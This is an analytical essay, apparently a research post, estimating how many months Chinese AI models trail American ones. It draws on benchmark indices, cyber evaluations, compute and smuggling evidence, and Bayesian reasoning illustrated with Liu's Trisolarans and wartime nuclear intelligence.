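From 2023 to about the end of 2025, when the data end, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The 14-month gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. GPT-4 was unusually hard for American companies to beat too. According to Epoch AI, it led the index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

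Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The seven-month figure comes from a different comparison, so it can't be used to measure the change.

The four-month figure also relies on a lenient test of whether the follower has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the gap in the same data was six months.

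Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July. Using preliminary results, scaling01 calculated an index score of 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. In September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months for open-weight models, based on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Mozilla's figure is close to Epoch AI's. The Institute for Progress's estimate is a little higher, at 6.5 months. The nine months that Ahmed reported in late November is a forecast of how far the lag could grow.

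### Three per cent and half a year

Other analysts report the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March, midway through the period for which Epoch AI found a four-month lag.

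The gap between two models can be measured in score or in time, and both measures can be right. Arena, a website that compares AI models, asks people to choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote each, and converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Suppose the best American model has a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese one 1,455, which is 3% lower. Under the usual chess formula, people would prefer the American model's answer 56% of the time. If the top rating rises by 90 points a year, the Chinese model is also half a year behind. Whether the 3% gap is large depends on how long it takes to gain those 45 points.

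Percentage gaps also depend on where the scale starts. Kimi K3 scores 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, 3.4% below the 161 that scaling01 estimates for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 9%.

On tests with a maximum score, a percentage gap can shrink even when the follower isn't catching up. Suppose the best American score goes from 50 to 70, 85, 92 and 96 at six-month intervals, and Chinese models are always six months behind. The gap then falls from 29% to 18%, 8% and 4%.

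This might explain part of a Bloomberg Intelligence finding described in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. On the LiveBench tests, the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% by the autumn, when DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model still lost 14% more marks than Anthropic's. But the gap narrowed within a year, so some of the change may well be real progress by DeepSeek.

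*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by one fixed set of tests, because people design each test for the models of its time. An old test is too easy to separate today's best models, while older models may all score near zero on a new one. Epoch AI's index reduces this problem by estimating how difficult each test is, but it still works only if enough models have taken tests of overlapping difficulty.

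Rankings are even harder to interpret. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released several better models, some probably only slightly better than each other.

### One model on several tests

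The choice of tests matters even more than the choice of units, as the results for Kimi K3 show:

| Test | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|
| Arena votes on front-end coding | Ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older |

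The Arena result prompted Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The other three results come from scaling01, who considers the Artificial Analysis index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability, because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of it. Front-end coding, which produces the part of a website that users see, is narrower still. AGI has to do scientific research, so FrontierMath and the broader index are probably more relevant to it than web page design.

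Official testers have measured hacking more carefully than any other ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these tasks as American models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

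AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its results don't measure abilities other than hacking. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index shows a similar gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

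*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The results are much less favourable to Kimi K3 than the Arena votes. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times.

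The agencies also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. But the agencies call their results preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders.

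They did not convert these scores into months, and a conversion might hide the size of the difference. AISI says that two models in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. A model just below the level reached by those jumps and one far below it could have almost the same lag, because lag measures how long ago the leader moved ahead, not how far.

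### Unreleased models

All these lags compare release dates, but a company can use a model before it releases it. If one knew when each company had finished its models, one could correct for this:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, possibly not the final one, from 24 February 2026. Selected customers got the model on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, which has a similar score, in June. Dating this level of ability from Fable 5's release would put it three and a half months too late.

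Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but nobody has comparable evidence about what they keep back. If they typically held a model back for one month while Anthropic held its best for three and a half, a measured lag of five months would mean a true lag of seven and a half. If both waited equally long, the measured lag would be correct. Epoch AI thinks unreleased models make its estimate too low, because leading closed developers sometimes keep their best models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. scaling01 adds that more thorough safety testing in America could account for another month.

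### Tuning and distillation

Developers know which public tests people will use to judge their models, and can train for them. The usual check against this is a private test, whose questions they haven't seen. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

CAISI found the same with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two or three months old. CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it closer to GPT-5 and about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder suspects that CAISI, a government agency, has a political agenda, and notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap, while CAISI sees the gap widening. Even if CAISI has an agenda, it could still be right that DeepSeek chose flattering tests.

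Moonshot may have done so too. It published Kimi K3's results on 35 tests, 24 of which measured vision or work as an agent. According to scaling01, none of the 35 covered cybersecurity or serious mathematics. Outside testers later found Kimi K3 weak in both subjects.

Distillation could have a similar effect. A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers learns most about the kinds of question it asked, so if it asked mainly about popular subjects, its scores there would rise more than its ability elsewhere. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times. The White House's science adviser had accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder argues that the model's poor results on hacking support such allegations.

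That is possible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards that limit help with hacking, so there would be less to copy. But Moonshot might have put less effort into hacking than into coding. And if a distilled model can do a task, the ability is real wherever it came from. The lag is misleading only when people use it to predict how the model will do on a different kind of work.

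Some errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Position and speed

A lead, as defined at the start, is the time before the follower matches what the leader can do today. The lags above are the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The two differ whenever the leader and follower move at different speeds:

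lag = gap in points ÷ leader's past speed

lead = gap in points ÷ follower's future speed

In early 2026, closed models led open-weight models by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's models have been gaining 18 points a year, even without counting Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's about 14. At those rates, if Moonshot were eight points behind Anthropic, it would be where Anthropic was 5.3 months earlier and would need about seven months to reach Anthropic's current level.

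This is also the source of scaling01's higher figures. If its trend continues, Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level around 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model. The best Chinese models as a group would reach it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

Mozilla's data suggest the opposite, with the length of task that open-weight models can finish doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If open-weight models are now 4.4 months behind, they can finish tasks 57% as long as closed models can, and at these rates they would overtake them in about 11 months. scaling01's trends show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's index.

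Estimates of speed are therefore much less reliable than estimates of position. A follower's speed also may not last. It can move quickly while the leader shows it which methods work, but would probably slow down once it had to find them itself.

### Counting chips and data centres

Another way to judge a rival is to estimate its compute. Nobody can tune a model to improve that estimate, and it gives some warning, because a company has to build a data centre before it can train anything there.

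Large data centres are difficult to hide from satellites. An analyst can estimate how much power a site can use from the number of cooling units and the size of the electrical substation. At the earlier figure of 1.4 gigawatts for a million H100s, a 700-megawatt site could run about 500,000 of them. If the owner has filled it with chips that do a third as much work per watt, the site is equivalent to only about 170,000 H100s. Analysts can compare the total for all sites with estimates of how many chips a country has made and imported.

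Satellite images do not show which chips are inside a building, whether the racks are full, or whether the owner is using them to train a new model or to recommend videos. A count of sites in China would also miss the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and could easily miss smuggled chips in ordinary buildings. If effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a twofold error in the number of chips changes the estimated lag by about three months.

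Even a perfect count of a company's chips would not show its methods or what it had copied. The measured lag is about half of what the Institute for Progress expects from compute alone. But chips still matter after a follower has caught up on tests, because they determine how many copies of a model the follower can run.

National totals for other inputs can mislead too. China generates more electricity than the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, according to Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. More electricity would let China run less efficient chips, but it couldn't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

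### How large a lead is enough

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to pace their progress. Qian quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

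On the figures above, if American companies stopped improving their models, a follower eight points behind and improving by 14 points a year would catch up in seven months. If they kept improving at half the follower's speed, it would take 14 months. Both estimates assume the follower would keep its speed, but it might slow down if it had fewer new American models to learn from.

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Chinese models have repeatedly tested months behind, but people who fear losing the race point to China's engineers, electricity or data, which often matter little to frontier models. Without a stated target, any lead can seem too small, so people can always say they need to get further ahead before slowing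 down.

Amodei could reasonably reply that the right number depends on what the time is for, but he or a government would then have to name the work and say how long it would take. Three months of extra safety testing would fit within any of the lags measured on Epoch AI's index in 2026. Six months would be risky, because it would use up the whole lead on the stricter version of Epoch AI's estimate and exceed it on the more generous one. A year would be too long even on scaling01's central forecasts, unless Chinese developers slowed down as well.

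## What a rival's behaviour reveals about its position

Humanity in Liu's novel can't test the Trisolarans' abilities, so it has to judge them by what they do. Mowshowitz inferred from their sabotage that they couldn't be very far ahead. Governments reason in much the same way about foreign laboratories they can't enter.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change such a judgement. In terms of odds:

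odds that the rival is near, after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a near rival would behave this way, divided by the chance that a distant one would. If 80% of near rivals would sabotage us and only 5% of distant ones would, the ratio is 16. Mowshowitz had a reason for thinking the ratio is high. But he didn't discuss the odds that the rival was near before we saw its behaviour, which matter just as much.

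### How old an alien rival is likely to be

Countries on the same planet trade with and copy each other, which limits how far ahead one can get. Civilisations that evolved around different stars have no such connection, and one could easily have started long before the other.

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) argue in *Contact Inequality* that any civilisation we come into contact with will probably be older than ours, because longer-lived civilisations have more time to be found. Suppose that 99 in every 100 civilisations last 1,000 years and the other lasts a million years. About 91% of the civilisations in existence at any given moment would then be long-lived.

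One model assumes that a civilisation is as likely to end in one year as in any other, which roughly fits the survival of biological families in the fossil record. It also assumes that the chance of contact is proportional to how long a civilisation lasts. Under these assumptions, the civilisations we might contact are, on average, twice as old as civilisations in general.

How old that is depends on an assumption, because the only known example is humanity, which hasn't ended yet. Kipping and his co-authors have to choose an upper limit for the average lifetime of civilisations, and the expected age of the one we meet works out at about a third of that limit when the limit is large. They mention age differences of millions or even billions of years, but only as possibilities. If we count humanity as 100 years old, roughly the time since people began broadcasting by radio, their formula gives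 these results:

| Upper limit on the average lifetime | Chance that a contacted civilisation is under 1,000 years old |
|---|---|
| 940 years | 87% |
| 1 million years | 4% |
| 17 million years | 1% |

Kipping and colleagues consider a limit like the one in the top row conservative, because it practically rules out civilisations that last millions of years. Even under that limit, the other civilisation has a 74% chance of being older than ours. So we can fairly safely expect a rival to be older, but not millions of years older.

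The result reverses if civilisations become much harder to detect as they age. Kipping and his co-authors doubt that this is common, since hiding would take deliberate effort and a lot of resources. But in Liu's galaxy, old civilisations hide because others destroy anyone they notice, so those that answer a radio message are more likely to be young or careless. The Trisolarans' age is also a poor guide to their technology, because in the third book their progress had stalled for eons until contact with humans restarted it.

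*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why we appeared so early in the history of the universe. If evolution has to complete several very unlikely steps to produce intelligence, most civilisations should appear much later than we did. The paper suggests that some civilisations expand quickly and take over the places where later ones would have evolved, so anyone who appears in empty space has to appear early. In its model, we could meet such a civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. On that timescale, it would be a remarkable coincidence for two civilisations to be nearly the same age. Even a difference of 1% of 200 million years would put their starting dates 2 million years apart.

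A hostile neighbour four light years away would be an even bigger coincidence. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should not expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, unless fewer than about one in 10,000 start expanding.

Hanson and his co-authors also have to explain why astronomers see no regions of space that aliens have visibly altered. They answer that the aliens would expand so fast that they would arrive soon after the light from their expansion did. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests instead that machines could spread without making conspicuous changes. If so, an old rival could be much closer than we would expect from the lack of visible changes.

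### If technology has a ceiling

A difference of a million years might not matter if both sides had already run out of things to invent. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, as long as they don't effectively stop doing research. The order in which they fund different fields would affect only when they got there.

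If the conjecture is true, a civilisation a billion years old might have no important capability that a much younger one lacked. Two old rivals would have the same weapons, and the one with more energy, matter or territory would presumably win. Hanson's model assumes that expanding civilisations stop where they meet, which is what we would expect if neither could overpower the other.

A ceiling on technology would also limit the head start of an old civilisation over a young one. Suppose that the last important invention is 4,000 years of normal progress away from us, and the Trisolarans already have it. They can't advance any further, so humanity could catch up by making 4,000 years of progress in 400 years, ten times the normal pace. That would be very hard, but no harder if the Trisolarans had reached the ceiling millions of years ago.

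Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technologies might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone to develop, however long they tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. The Trisolarans' long stall is a different problem, because the conjecture applies only if research continues. Even if there is a ceiling, nobody knows where it is, so reaching it may take much more than 4,000 years.

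### What sabotage adds

Suppose the odds against a near rival are 100 to 1, which is about what the bottom row of the table above implies, and that sabotage is 16 times as likely from a near rival as from a distant one. These numbers are only an illustration. After an act of sabotage, the odds in favour of a near rival become 16 to 100, so its probability is 16 ÷ 116, or about 14%. That is almost 14 times what it was before, but the Trisolarans are still probably far ahead.

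| Odds against a near rival beforehand | Chance of a near rival if the likelihood ratio is 2 | Chance if it is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 2% | 14% |
| 10 to 1 | 17% | 62% |
| Even | 67% | 94% |

Even odds might be reasonable for two countries with similar economies, and Mowshowitz's inference would then be good. For aliens, the starting odds should be much less favourable.

A ratio of 16 may also be too high, because sabotage can be cheap insurance. It is worth doing whenever:

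cost of sabotage < reduction in the chance of defeat × loss from defeat

If defeat would mean extinction, even a very powerful civilisation might devote resources to removing a one-in-10,000 risk. If half of distant rivals did so, rather than 5%, the ratio would fall from 16 to 1.6, and the chance that the Trisolarans are near would fall from 14% to under 2%.

The Trisolarans give a different reason for the sabotage, which is how fast human technology is advancing. We can probably believe them here, since they didn't know that anyone could lie until they met humans. But they could have this fear even with a large lead. By the earlier catch-up arithmetic, if humans advance ten times as fast as the Trisolarans and have 400 years, the Trisolarans should worry about any lead shorter than 3,600 years.

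This helps Mowshowitz more than it hurts him. He wanted to know whether humanity had a chance, which depends on whether humans can close the gap in time, not on whether it is small. If the Trisolarans sabotage humanity because they expect to lose otherwise, they at least believe humans can close it. But they formed this belief about a humanity with working particle accelerators, so once the sabotage succeeds, it no longer says much about humanity's chances.

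We also have to consider how the Trisolarans sabotaged our experiments. A near rival might want to ruin them, but it probably couldn't turn a proton into a computer. Suppose one near rival in 50 could make such a computer, called a sophon, compared with half of distant ones. That gives a second likelihood ratio of 0.04, and multiplying it by the original 16 gives 0.64. The chance that the Trisolarans are near is then about 0.6%, lower than before we knew about the sabotage.

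The speed of the Trisolaran fleet is better evidence for Mowshowitz's argument than the sabotage. Human engineers later build faster ships without any new fundamental physics. A civilisation millions of years ahead would presumably have built faster ships too, particularly if its own planet was barely habitable. The Trisolarans seem to be far ahead in particle physics but not in propulsion, so their lead can't be described by a single number. They are also improving, and by the third book they have ships that travel at the speed of light.

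Sabotage doesn't show which side is ahead. The United States restricted China's access to chips while American companies had the best models, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that was behind would threaten to sabotage the leader. The American restrictions fit the idea that people sabotage rivals they consider close, since the measured lag between American and Chinese models is only months. But governments also restrict exports to countries that are far behind them.

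A victim can learn more from sabotage by experimenting. Mowshowitz suggests trying many kinds of research to see which ones the Trisolarans allow. If they disrupted one kind of quantum computer and ignored another, that would suggest they feared the first, but it wouldn't prove it, because they make mistakes. For example, they watched Luo Ji build the network he later used to threaten them, and left him alone because they couldn't see how it could hurt them.

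### Guessing at nuclear rivals

Governments spent much of the 1940s and 1950s trying to work out how far their rivals had got with nuclear weapons and missiles. We now know most of the answers, so we can check which kinds of evidence were useful.

In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army released him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western project.

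The silence about fission research was deliberate. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* describes how physicists tried to arrange a voluntary ban on publishing fission data in spring 1939. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and most publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published.

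Flyorov's inference was good because he knew the field well enough to expect more papers on fission. Physicists had published nearly 100 in the year after its discovery, and the subject was too interesting for everyone to have dropped it. But the war had made published research scarce in other fields too. TIME reported that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one, and that American scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship". Someone who knew nothing about fission could have attributed the missing papers to the war.

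Flyorov also could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. In the first half of 1942 their project was still mainly research. They built the first working reactor that December and tested a bomb in July 1945, about three years after he detected the project.

German physicists could have noticed the same silence. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns against concluding that they missed it just because Germany didn't build a bomb. They might have known a little and not believed it, or failed to tell the right people.

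The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the American reactor work in Chicago, warned that German bombs could start falling in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that German scientists knew what American ones did and had started earlier. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme.

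By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. Agents could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, too easily for someone working on an urgent secret weapon, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not convinced, because failing to find a project didn't prove that none existed.

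Bayes' rule shows that both sides had a point. If the British would have noticed a full-scale project 90% of the time, then failing to notice one should have cut the odds tenfold. Someone who began at even odds would then put the chance of a German bomb at 9%. That makes it unlikely, but Groves could reasonably take that chance seriously when the bomb would be Hitler's.

Groves sent a team of scientists and intelligence officers, the Alsos Mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies. By November 1944 they had studied captured documents, questioned scientists and checked river water for radioactivity, which a large reactor would have released. They concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the Germans were still just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended. The Americans had achieved one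 in December 1942, so Germany was more than two years behind on that step alone.

In February 1943, nearly three months after the American reactor started up, Norwegian commandos working with the British blew up equipment at a plant in Norway that made heavy water for the German nuclear project. Anyone in Berlin who reasoned as Mowshowitz did might have concluded from the raid that Germany was close to a bomb. In fact, the Allies were already well ahead, but they didn't know it and attacked the plant as a precaution.

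They then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. Holloway (1996) notes that estimates of when it would have a bomb differed widely. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three weeks earlier, on 29 August. The analysts knew too little about Soviet uranium supplies, and Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, which saved time the Americans had spent on research.

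The Soviet government did not announce its nuclear test. The United States learned of it because Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for a system to detect Soviet explosions from a distance. The system was ready just in time, and the radioactive debris it collected confirmed the test within weeks.

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, a difference they called the "missile gap". Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about mass production, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, mainly because of photographs from the new Corona satellites, and the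 true number was probably about four. The missiles were so heavy that they had to travel by rail, so analysts could search along the railway lines.

The best evidence in these cases was something a rival in a different position could hardly have produced. Fresh plutonium fallout is practically impossible without a nuclear explosion, so its likelihood ratio was enormous. Khrushchev would have boasted whether he had four missiles or four hundred, so his boasts had a ratio of about 1. Missing papers fell in between, because they were good evidence that the Americans were interested in a bomb but poor evidence of how soon they would have one.

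Reliable signals usually came late. Fallout appears only after a test, and a satellite can photograph a missile site only once construction has started. When analysts tried to predict a rival's progress, they often had to assume that it was working much as they were. As a result, they overestimated Germany's progress, because Germany had chosen not to make the same effort, and underestimated the Soviet Union's, because the Soviets could copy American work.

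### Smuggling and copying

Chinese companies smuggle chips, which suggests that they can't get enough good ones legally. The smuggling doesn't show that their models are far behind. American companies are short of chips too, and 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon doesn't expect to meet its customers' demand for computing this year or next. But Chinese buyers will go to more trouble to get chips. In one case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

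Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year for AI, although people normally use them for games and design. The cards fall just below the export limits, so buying them is legal. Companies would be less likely to buy them if they could get all the dedicated AI chips they wanted, so the purchases are fairly good evidence of a shortage, though they also ease it.

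The number of smugglers caught is a bad measure of how much smuggling there is. More arrests could mean either more smuggling or better policing. The network that used the false labels moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025.

Trade records are more useful, because customs officers collect them routinely. After Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The drop suggests much of the earlier trade depended on chips whose exporters couldn't easily get permits. But some buyers may have found other routes, or left the servers in Malaysia and used them remotely from China.

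Distillation is stronger evidence about the models. A developer has little reason to copy a model no better than its own, so large-scale copying suggests the copier is behind, at least in the subjects it asks about. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that would be about 150 billion tokens, nearly 40 times what Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

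Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a Chinese company secretly has a model as good as the best American one. If a company with such a model would distil from Claude 30% of the time, and one without it 90% of the time, then seeing the company distil should cut the odds that it has one to a third of what they were. The probability falls from 5% to about 1.7%. These figures are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make distillation evidence that a company has such a model.

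The amount of copying doesn't show how far behind the Chinese company is. A company two months behind might copy as eagerly as one a year behind, and would probably make better use of what it got. If the copying stopped, the company might have caught up, or Anthropic might just have blocked its accounts. Stopping would be a sign of parity only if the company could have continued.

Chinese officials might infer from American export controls that Washington considers them close enough to be worth restricting, and that it thinks compute is where they are weakest. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027, although Beijing seemed to signal that China could manage without them when it told companies not to buy the H200. Chinese companies' efforts to get American chips are probably better evidence of what they need than their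 government's instructions to refuse them.

### Secrecy and hidden projects

Flyorov's method works less well on AI companies, because secrecy has become normal. Suppose that 90% of companies with an important new method would keep quiet about it, and that 70% of companies without one would also keep quiet about their work, for commercial reasons. Silence is then only about 1.3 times as likely from a company with such a method as from one without. Sutskever's refusal to describe his ideas is therefore almost no evidence that they work.

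A sudden change would be more informative. If several leading Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models at once, or if researchers known for work on a particular problem all stopped publishing, it would look more like the silence of 1942. Even then, the companies might just want to earn more from their models, or the government might have ordered them to keep quiet even if they had discovered nothing.

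Physical evidence is harder to explain away, as it was with the Soviet missiles. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates the size of the largest possible secret cluster by counting chips. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that.

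The Institute for Progress estimates that China has compute equal to 4.6 million H100s. If all the untraced chips were H100s in Chinese hands, and the estimate had missed every one, China would have about 22% more compute than estimated. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that equals about one month of progress. The estimate presumably already includes some of these chips as smuggled ones, so the real error may be smaller.

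A single hidden cluster could still matter if someone used it for one large training run. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts their power consumption at about 130 megawatts. A government could watch the electricity grid for an unexplained load of that size. But some reactors on aircraft carriers produce as much or more, so a country with a nuclear navy might be able to power a secret site without using the grid. An underground site could also look like any other large construction project.

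*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are data centres and chips, and it needs relatively few of them. AlexNet, for example, ran on two GPUs. To find a project like that, a government would have to intercept its communications, find an insider willing to talk, or run sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit researchers for a secret project and see who accepts.
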